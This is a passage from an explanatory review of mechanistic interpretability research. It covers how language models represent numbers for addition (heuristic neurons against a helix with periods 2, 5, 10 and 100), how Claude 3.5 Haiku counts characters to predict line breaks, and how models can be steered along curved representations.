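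Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of heuristic: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of unrelated results such as 4, 5 and 7. To test whether a neuron matched a heuristic that applied to k problems, they took the k problems on which the neuron contributed most. They counted a match if the heuristic applied to at least 60% of these. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one heuristic.

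That threshold is strict for narrow heuristics but lenient for broad ones. About half of all problems have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would match "first operand even" on about 50% of its top problems by chance. We would need the match rate for neurons with scrambled responses to judge the 91% figure.

The ablation experiments are better evidence for the labels. When the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label, accuracy on the problems that label applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. When they took one problem at a time, switching off neurons whose labels fitted it lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they tested.

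So the labels predict which neurons matter for which problems. It is less clear whether they describe the neurons well enough to reproduce the arithmetic, because the neurons left in place always kept their real activity. A stronger test would replace each neuron's activity with the on-or-off pattern its label implies and check whether the model still answers correctly.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J and gave it sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer for each number and took the Fourier transform along the number line, which showed strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in a nearly straight line. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

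h(n) = C · [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), …, sin(2πn/100)]

Here C is a matrix of fitted coefficients, and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period this would be an ordinary helix, but with four it is a line plus four circles, which the paper calls a generalised helix. It has nine functions of n, although one of them, sin(2πn/2), is zero for every whole number.

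Smoothness alone is unlikely to explain a wave as fast as period 2, but a peak in the spectrum still doesn't show that a network can use the pattern. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same three peaks in every language model they examined, and also in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained an LSTM whose period-10 component was stronger than a transformer's, yet a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's number vectors, because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups overlapped.

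Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiment tests whether GPT-J uses the helix. They ran the model on a problem a′ + b, replaced the state at a′ with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the score of the answer to a + b rose. For comparison, they also patched in the full state for a, and a version that kept only its first nine principal components. They did the same for five other tasks.

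| Task | Full state | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the full state's effect and did better than the same number of principal components. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect. These two results rule out the explanation that the helix works only because nine functions can fit anything.

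On the last three tasks the helix did worse than the principal components, so the model must use structure that the formula leaves out. The clearest case is the equation x − a = 0, where the model only has to repeat a, but the helix reproduced just 68% of the effect.

### Adding 27 and 35 with angles

On the period-10 circle, consecutive numbers are 36° apart. So 27 is at 27 × 36° = 972°, which is the same as 252°, and 35 is at 1,260°, or 180°. Adding the angles gives 432°, or 72°, which is two steps from zero, so the units digit of the sum is 2. On the period-100 circle each step is 3.6°, so 27 is at 97.2° and 35 is at 126°. These add to 223.2°, which is the position of 62.

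Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after an earlier account of small networks trained on modular addition. A network that has the cosines and sines of the angles, but not the angles themselves, can add them with the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

For 252° and 180°, these give (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31 and (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95, the coordinates of 72°.

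The period-100 circle alone could identify any number from 0 to 99, but 61 and 62 are so close together on it that a little noise would confuse them. On the period-2 circle they are at opposite points. But 62 and 162 are at the same point on all four circles, so only the line can separate them.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the positions of a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the position of a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores. At some layers, the nine-function helix for a + b did better in patching than 27 principal components of the last token's state. But the researchers could not find the multiplications that the identities require. They know the central step's inputs and output, and the Clock algorithm is their hypothesis about how the model computes one from the other. The helix for a + b was also less effective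 in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

### A heuristic as a place on the helix

A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the state. If the state lies on the helix, that sum is a linear term in n plus one cosine for each circle. If only the period-5 circle has weight, the sum could be cos(2π(n − 2)/5), which is 1 when n has a remainder of 2 on division by 5, 0.31 for remainders of 1 and 3, and −0.81 for remainders of 0 and 4. If the neuron then subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative values with zero, it responds only to a remainder of 2. Nikankin and colleagues matched a neuron in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B to this remainder for both operands.

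Range heuristics can arise in the same way. The function cos(2π(n − 65)/100) repeats every hundred, and between 0 and 99 it exceeds 0.56 only for the integers from 50 to 80. A neuron with that threshold therefore responds to 50–80, and also to 150–180 and 250–280. A digit pattern such as "tens digit 5" is a narrower range that also repeats every hundred.

This also shows a limit of the two-digit helix. The neuron in layer 24 responds to results from 150 to 180. A weight on the line could favour the highest or lowest of the three ranges, but not the middle one alone. The neuron must therefore receive information about the hundreds that the line and the four circles don't provide.

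*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) plots two number neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, one with a bell-shaped response that peaks near 18 and one whose response changes steadily in one direction. Each neuron responded nearly the same way to digits and number words. We would expect the bell shape from a local response on the helix and the steady change from weight on the line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea on 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. The model still got 80% of the sums right when all its other neurons were set to their average activity. They fitted each neuron's input with a line and four cosines in each of a, b and a + b, which takes 27 numbers per neuron. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

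This is good evidence that most of what these neurons contribute depends on position on the helix. But it comes from GPT-J, whereas the most detailed account of heuristic neurons comes from Llama 3 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of Llama's top neurons show patterns unlike those they found. The two groups also tested GPT-J under different conditions. It got 80.5% of sums right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which put an instruction before each problem and kept operands below 100, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which had no instruction and used operands up to 300.

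In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream that controls the model's answer. They then looked for MLP neurons in layer 18 whose output falls largely within that subspace, and found 28, or 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

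The activity of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output goes to the circle with the same period. For the question "what time is four hours after 18:00?", each neuron's output was drawn as an arrow on its circle, scaled by the neuron's activity. The arrows on each circle added up to an arrow pointing to the position of 22. This is the same calculation as the population vector used for the motor cortex, with positions on a circle in place of directions of arm movement.

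The heuristic and population accounts describe the same mechanism here. One of the 28 neurons responds when the sum is odd, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder heuristic. Switching off this neuron and its counterpart for even sums moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. Only the geometry explains why the neurons' contributions combine to give the correct answer, because the labels just describe what each neuron does.

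The same 28 neurons suggest how a model might do the multiplications in the Clock algorithm. In Llama, an MLP neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the state, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. If one sum gave cos α and the other cos β, the product would be

cos α · cos β = ½cos(α + β) + ½cos(α − β)

A second neuron could supply −sin α · sin β, which cancels the unwanted second term. About 17 of the 28 neurons took one operand in each factor on questions about months, weekdays and hours, but all 28 mixed both operands in both factors on plain addition. The evidence for this simple account is therefore weakest on the task it is meant to explain. The researchers also had to enlarge the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, which suggests later layers use other information too.

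### Digits

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons whose activity distinguishes the additions at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. When they ran that problem and patched in the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer changed from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, patching produced the intended answer, with the targeted digit from the second problem and the other digits from the first, in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

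In a small survey, heuristic neurons tended to belong to the group for the digit their heuristic concerned. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits.

The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit, so the units group might consist of neurons that use those circles. But the two descriptions can make different predictions. Suppose we start from 578 and change only those three circles, to indicate a units digit of 2. The state is still at 78 on the period-100 circle. A readout that added up the support from all the circles would score 582 above 572 because 582 is closer to 578, whereas separate digit circuits would give 572.

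In one case from their test of carrying, Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. They conclude that other neurons handle the carry. The result also counts against a single period-100 circle as Llama's code for the last two digits, although not every pair separates the two predictions as clearly as this one. In their main experiment on the units group, the original answer lost 79 points of probability, but the other combinations of old and new digits gained only 49. The remaining 30 points went to other answers, and it would be useful to know whether these were near misses of the kind the helix predicts.

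Other evidence suggests that the digits are not fully independent. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found directions in the residual stream that change one digit of Llama 3 8B's answer. Directions learned with one value of the next higher digit mostly failed with another value. They worked again after Yan applied a rotation fitted to the two sets of directions, while a random rotation did not help. Unlike a list of neuron labels, a helix could explain at least part of this result, because a small step around its period-100 circle follows the tangent, which turns by 36° whenever the tens digit rises by one. Yan did not test this explanation.

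### Symbols, words and code

If neurons respond to a number's position, they should respond in much the same way however the problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the important neurons in three Llama models separately for symbols, word problems and Python code, then kept the neurons that were important in all three formats. In Llama 3 8B, between 100 and 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough to restore almost full performance on addition and subtraction.

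The researchers also found problems that the model solved in one format but missed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons' activity corrected almost none. They infer that the failures came from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model had already computed the answer in the successful run, and copying late activity from that run may have supplied it.

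The heuristic labels were less stable across formats than the set of neurons. For addition, only 54% of the shared neurons had the same types of heuristic in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. The labelling method may explain part of this. A neuron can have several labels, and a small change in its response can add or remove one at the 60% threshold. The same change would only slightly alter a description of the neuron's position and width on the helix.

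### Errors

The helix makes a specific prediction about mistakes. Suppose that a token's score is the sum, over the four circles, of the cosine of the angle between its position and that of the correct answer. If the answer is 62, the scores are:

| Token | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 52 or 72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
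| 61 or 63 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

The most likely wrong answers are therefore off by ten. In GPT-J, nearly three quarters of the wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten. Failing to carry could also produce answers ten too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more linked to carrying than other errors were.

Heuristic labels are compatible with this pattern, since 52 and 62 share a last digit and many remainders. But they don't predict how often each mistake occurs unless we also know how strongly every neuron raises every token's score. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more heuristics applied to the problems the model missed than to those it solved, although they had expected that it might miss problems because too few applied. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was a little lower on the missed problems, but that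 comes close to restating that the model missed them.

Geometry helps predict which addition problems another model gets wrong. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and write the sum digit by digit. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For example, if the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, the quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If the estimate had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a true value of 0.98 would end up above 1 about a third of the time, while a value of 0.5 almost never would. As the proposal predicts, the model's errors clustered where the quantity was close to a whole number.

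### Unfamiliar numbers

A collection of learned patterns should become unreliable outside the numbers it covers, whereas adding angles works for any pair of numbers with accurate positions, even if the pair never occurred in training. A model with a good helix may still be unable to add longer numbers. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Numbers that span several tokens also need an extra procedure to combine the parts.

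*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a model whose number representations improved in periodic structure, but whose accuracy collapsed on sums with more digits. It notes that longer numbers test both the number representation and the procedure for adding, so the failure could lie in either. Either way, a clear circular representation of the last digit is poor evidence that a model has a general rule for addition.

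### How to separate the two accounts

If every heuristic neuron responded only to position on the helix, no test of the model's answers could separate the two accounts, because they would describe the same function. To test whether the neurons depend on anything else, we could replace each operand's state with its helix fit, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, but record each of the top 3,200 neurons instead of only the final scores. Neurons that keep their usual response need only the helix. We could then switch off the neurons whose response changes and see how much of the arithmetic depends on them. Llama 3 8B would be the best model for this, since its heuristic neurons already have labels.

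We can also compare the accounts by how much they compress the activity and how much of the network's performance they preserve. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes accuracy and simplicity as competing goals and calls an explanation good if it improves on the best trade-off so far. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) made this comparison rigorous for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, by turning explanations of the networks into proofs of lower bounds on their accuracy. Better explanations gave shorter proofs, and more faithful ones gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that many small errors, with no pattern to exploit, added up.

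For GPT-J, a full record of 4,587 neurons on 10,000 sums contains about 46 million numbers. The helix fits need 27 numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 in total. That is 370 times fewer, but about a quarter of the performance is lost. If neurons with the same period had responses of the same shape and differed only in their preferred position, the description could be much shorter. Nikankin and colleagues' labels need only a type and one or two parameters per neuron, perhaps 10,000 numbers for 3,200 neurons. But they can't be compared with the helix fits on the same scale until someone measures how well the model performs with the labels in place of the real activity.

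### When there is no compact geometry

A set of heuristics has no compact geometric summary if the neurons' responses have nothing in common. If each neuron responded to its own arbitrary list of numbers, knowing the responses of 199 neurons would not help us predict the 200th, and a description of the population would have to include every neuron's list.

Counting principal components doesn't reliably test this, because the activity of neurons with narrow responses spread evenly around a circle has a high embedding dimension but an intrinsic dimension of one.

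Some of the neurons used for division respond to sets of results that are closer to arbitrary, such as 4, 5 and 7, which do not form a range or share a remainder under any divisor greater than 1. The helix also did worse than principal components on some tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5. A geometric account may therefore suit addition much better than other arithmetic.

Transformers that learn addition do not always develop the familiar circles. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums in which every number was a single token. The learned number vectors varied with the training method and the random seed, and linear probes could not recover remainders from them. One of these networks nevertheless learned to add pairs that were not in its training data. When the numbers were long enough to need several tokens, the networks consistently developed the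 periods 2, 5 and 10, because each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000. These results concern only the number vectors, so the network that generalised may have developed some other geometry in its later layers. An analyst would have to look for it in that network and could not assume it would resemble the helix in GPT-J.

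## How far has geometry explained a complete mechanism in a language model?

The helix account of addition in GPT-J lacks an intermediate step, because nobody has found the multiplications that would add the angles. Researchers have a more complete account of a simpler task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text should end, from the lengths of individual tokens to the choice between another word and a line break.

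### The task

Source code, old emails and scanned articles often have a fixed line width, so a new line begins whenever the next word would not fit. Readers can see the edge of the page, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, without character counts or a mark at the line limit.

Suppose the limit is 50 characters per line and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, so the model should write the word. To get both cases right, the model needs the length of the current line, the limit implied by earlier lines, and the length of the word it would write next.

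The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put in new ones, at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Adding up the characters

A count is a sum, but the weights of an attention head add up to 1, so a head computes an average. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. Suppose a head gives each token since the last line break a small weight α and gives the rest of its weight to the line break itself, which contributes nothing. If the tokens have lengths ℓ1, …, ℓn, the head's output is

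α·ℓ1 + … + α·ℓn + (1 − αn)·0 = α · (number of characters so far)

With α = 0.05, a line of 42 characters gives 2.1. The method fails after 1/α = 20 tokens, when no weight is left for the line break.

Haiku's heads use rougher versions of this idea. One head in the first layer attends to the last line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. While it attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the line break entirely, about eight tokens must have gone by, so its default estimate is 40 characters. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads work in much the same way but shift their attention at different points in the line.

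Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.93). Eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. The researchers left the MLPs out of this part of the explanation because attention heads affected the count about four times as much.

The computation needs several heads partly because each first-layer head writes its estimate along roughly one direction. If head h writes gₕ(c)·vₕ when the count is c, where gₕ(c) is a number and vₕ is a fixed vector, one head can only move the state along a straight line. The sum of five heads' outputs can trace a curve in up to five dimensions. Heads in the second layer take this curve as part of their input and sharpen the estimate.

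### A curve in six dimensions

The researchers averaged the residual stream states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe could still predict the count from the residual stream almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), because it needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily. The 95% refers only to variance among the averages, since the states of individual tokens also vary with everything else in the text.

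A curve is a better way to store 150 values than a straight line, because all the vectors can have similar lengths while neighbours remain distinct. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise, so on a straight line the largest counts would need very long vectors. Transformers also normalise the length of the state before each layer reads it, which would squeeze the long vectors together.

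The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the model uses these six dimensions. When they set the leading directions to zero in one early layer, Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average vector for another count, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Making this change only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

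The substitution is the stronger of these results, because it shows that a particular count leads to a particular behaviour. But it would have worked equally well if the model had stored 150 unrelated vectors, one for each count. To show that the curve's shape matters, we need to find a later component that depends on that shape.

### Detecting the end of the line

At each line-break token, Haiku represents the width of the line that just ended along a similar curve. It compares the two curves using attention. An attention head multiplies the current state by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies each earlier state by another to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key determines how much attention that earlier position receives.

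We can see how a comparison might work by putting both quantities on a circle, with count c at the angle θc and width w at the angle θw. If the head's matrices rotate the counts forward by θd, the dot product is

cos(θ(w − c − d))

The dot product is largest when exactly d characters remain, whatever the line width. If width and character count lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to w·c, the width times the number of characters already on the line. This product does not measure the space remaining. It is 2,100 for a width of 50 with 8 characters left, and 5,000 for a width of 100 with 50 left.

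Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call boundary heads, that do something very close to this rotation. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After they multiplied the vectors by a boundary head's matrices, the highest similarity rose to nearly 1 and occurred when the width was slightly larger than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

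One such head is ambiguous in the same way as a single tuning curve: if it responds most when 11 characters remain, it responds equally to 5 and 17. Haiku resolves this ambiguity with sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. Each head's output varied almost entirely along one direction, but their sum traced a two-dimensional curve that separated all the relevant distances. These two dimensions accounted for 92% of the variance of the average states for different numbers of remaining characters. Removing them mainly impaired line-break prediction, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the probability of a break in the "aluminum" example.

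This is much closer to an explanation than the plot of the curve, because the head's weights show how it uses the shape. The researchers also say that, after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted there would have to be others. A sharper test would be to change a head's rotation by, say, three characters and check whether the model breaks lines three characters too early or too late.

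### Does the next word fit?

The boundary heads respond to the space remaining but not to the next word. The researchers averaged the states about 90% of the way through the model for each number of remaining characters and each length of the next token. The model represented these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature.

The model should break the line when the length of the next word, ℓ, exceeds the number of characters remaining, r. With r on one axis and ℓ on another, the line ℓ = r separates the two decisions, so a linear readout can make the choice. If both quantities lay along the same axis with the same sign, only r + ℓ would be readable, and a 9-character word with 8 spaces left would look the same as an 8-character word with 9 left. Any two independent directions would allow a readout to take the difference, but right angles also keep errors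 in one quantity from affecting the other.

On real text, the dividing plane from the averages achieved an AUC of 0.91. Given a random position where a line break is correct and a random one where it isn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's guess about the next word.

The explanation of this step is the least complete. The plane separates the right answers, but the evidence that the model uses it comes mainly from features that respond when the predicted word is too long and raise the score of a line break. Haiku doesn't seem to use the more general solution, which would be to shift all the probability of overlong words to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues also say there must be further machinery for words that span several tokens.

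### Character pairs that disrupt the count

If the account is right, it should predict how to make the model miscount. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@" in git diffs, which list changes to code. In these files, "@@" can be a sensible place to start counting.

The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. The counting heads gave some of their attention to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79, but usually left a line break as the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly delimiters or pairs found in code. The probability tended to fall further when the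 counting heads diverted more attention to the inserted pair.

This is good evidence about which heads do the counting and where they start, because the researchers chose "@@" by studying the heads and then predicted a failure in ordinary prose. It is weaker evidence about the curve, because a model that stored the count in any other form would also make errors if its heads attended to the wrong place.

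### Where the ripples come from

The curve bends back and forth, so the vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart have negative similarity, and those even further apart have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and show that it arises whenever many ordered points have to fit into a few dimensions.

Suppose we want points around a circle to be similar to their close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with as many dimensions as points. Because the similarity depends only on the gap between two points, the principal components are waves, as they are for phantom oscillations. If the peak is narrow, the slowest waves have nearly equal weight. Keeping only the constant component and the two slowest pairs of waves gives five dimensions, in which the similarity between points separated by an angle φ is

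(1 + 2cos φ + 2cos 2φ) / 5

This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 108°, 0 at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. The negative values and the second rise come from dropping the other dimensions, because the similarity we wanted had neither.

Ripples also appear in systems that do no counting. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often words occur near each other. It proves that if how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between their meanings, such as the interval between two years, then the principal components of the embeddings are waves. The slow waves produce circles and arcs, and the faster ones produce ripples. The formula matched embeddings of months and years as well as the states of a large language model.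 At moderate embedding sizes, the months kept their circular arrangement even when the researchers removed every sentence that named two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement for objects in the night sky.

So ripples are not evidence of a mechanism, which matters when reading attempts to find the same curve in other models, such as T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). T-Tech's probes recovered a token's position in the line from several open models, with a best R² from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the path through the first two principal components turned in the same direction at 99% of steps, by an average of 1.94° per character, or about 289° over the whole line. But the arc that PCA produces from a random walk also turns in one direction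 throughout, by about 233° in total. T-Tech describes its probe results as correlational and did not look for boundary heads. The results show that other models contain information about position, but we don't know whether they use it as Haiku does.

Some of the evidence from Haiku goes beyond smoothness. The text never states how many characters have gone by, so the model must compute the count before neighbouring counts can have similar vectors, and the interventions show that it uses the result. The boundary heads provide the best evidence about the shape itself, because they apply a linear map that slides the curve along itself, with useful offsets, when they could have applied any other map. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a head can compare count and width by rotation only because Haiku's curve allows this sliding, at least approximately, which most rippled curves do not. The fact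 that the curve allows it isn't evidence of more than smoothness, because smoothness alone can produce a curve made of pure waves, and such a curve always allows it.

### Ten features or one curve

The researchers started with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features, of the kind sparse autoencoders produce, rather than with the curve. They found ten features that respond to the number of characters in the line. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap so that two or three features are active at a time. The ranges widen as the count rises. When the researchers rebuilt the states from these ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the direction of each feature.

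The same activity can thus be described by how active each of the ten features is or by how far the state has moved along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this a duality, but they think the curve gives a much simpler description. If ten features for the count interact with ten features for the width, describing one boundary head takes a table of 100 weights, while describing it as a rotation takes roughly one number, its offset. They say that features break a mechanism into many small pieces and impose a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand it.

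"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" compares the ten features to place cells, rodent neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. It compares the features for the remaining space to boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. The features also respond to wider ranges as the count grows, as neural responses to number do. These similarities are suggestive, but place cells are physical neurons, whereas the features are directions in a learned dictionary. Training a dictionary to be sparse encourages it to cut a curve into pieces whether or not the model treats the pieces separately. Dictionaries of three different sizes found almost the same ranges, which counts in the features' favour, though some features split further into several that cover the same range of counts but respond most strongly at different line widths.

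The division is less tidy in other cases. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for concepts such as dates, temperatures and colours. An autoencoder could represent a curve efficiently with a small, fixed group of features that span the curve's subspace, or with a separate feature for each section. The trained autoencoders mixed the two approaches and used many more features than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. How features divided up the weekdays also depended on the type of autoencoder, so at least some of the pieces come from the method rather than the model.

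An intervention that strengthens a single feature can push the state off the curve instead of along it, because the feature points towards one part of the curve.

### Steering along a curve

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activity, which moves its state in a straight line. If the model's natural states lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them passes through states it rarely or never enters.

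Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The model's average states for distributions with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay on a curve.

They then tried to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. With the usual method, they added half the difference between the average states for 700 and 300. As the predicted mean approached 500, the predicted spread became much too large. When they instead fitted a smooth curve through the average states and moved the state along it, the mean shifted and the spread stayed close to 100.

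A straight path does not have to widen the prediction. If we average the log-probabilities of the distributions centred on 300 and 700, we get

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 40,000

in place of the squared distance, which is a normal distribution centred on 500 with the original spread. Averaging the probabilities themselves would instead raise the standard deviation to about 224. The widening therefore depends on how the model turns its states into probabilities, and we can't predict it from the curve alone.

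A wide prediction can also arise naturally. When the numbers in the prompt abruptly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predicted mean soon followed, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to recover. Steering along the straight path is a mistake if the goal is to change only the mean. Sarfati and colleagues also steered along directions taken from linear probes. A smoothly changing combination of these directions kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

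Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved steering paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Between Tuesday and Friday, the curved path moved probability through Wednesday and Thursday in order, while straight paths tended to make it jump between non-adjacent days. This may be because a straight path passes near the centre of the circle of days, where the signal for the days in between is weak. Tuesday and Friday are about 154° apart on a circle of seven days, so the midpoint of a straight path between them lies at only 22% of the radius from the centre.

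On average, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary outputs than those along straight lines. Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers drew the curve. It passes through the average state for each answer, and the average state for Wednesday, for example, can be expected to produce "Wednesday".

Their reverse experiment avoids most of this problem. They chose a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for states that would produce it, without constraining the search to follow the curve. The states they found lay closer to the curve than a straight path did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages). *Curveball Steering* (2026) adds a controlled comparison on artificial data, in which the advantage of curved steering grew with the curvature.

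In these experiments on language models, the researchers steered the quantity the model was about to output. The substitution in Haiku was more ambitious because the character count is an intermediate value that never appears in the output. Wurgaft and colleagues list control of such intermediate values as future work.

### What the analysis required

Line breaking is unusually easy to study. A short program can label every token with its true count and generate unlimited text of any width. The values have an obvious order, so the researchers knew which averages to compute and how to connect them. Gurnee and colleagues still made little progress when they began with probes and patching. They had not thought to separate the count from the width, and they did not expect to find the width only at line breaks. The sparse features led them to both discoveries, but at first dozens of features seemed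 vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only after tests on specially made text.

They say the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time. They did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible. Haiku's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic can't check the boundary heads directly.

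Most concepts are much harder to analyze geometrically. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the output reflects concepts such as refusal, flattery and persuasion less directly. No program can label a sentence with its position on a scale of flattery, and we don't know whether one scale would be enough. Sarfati and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical settings because continuous variables are harder to identify in ordinary language.

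Automatic searches may eventually reduce the work. Bhalla and colleagues grouped sparse features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for its links to the other features. Without using labels, the method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. They call the method unreliable because features that respond to several things blur the groups. Even a reliable version would supply only features, the equivalent of Haiku's ten counting features. Researchers would still have to find out which heads read the curve for measurement error and what the model does with it.

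## Why can an accurate description of representations miss the computation?

Researchers studying line breaking in Haiku knew what the model had to work out and could label every token with its true character count. Without such knowledge, researchers can describe a system's activity accurately and still not find out what it computes. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated this by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely.

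### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

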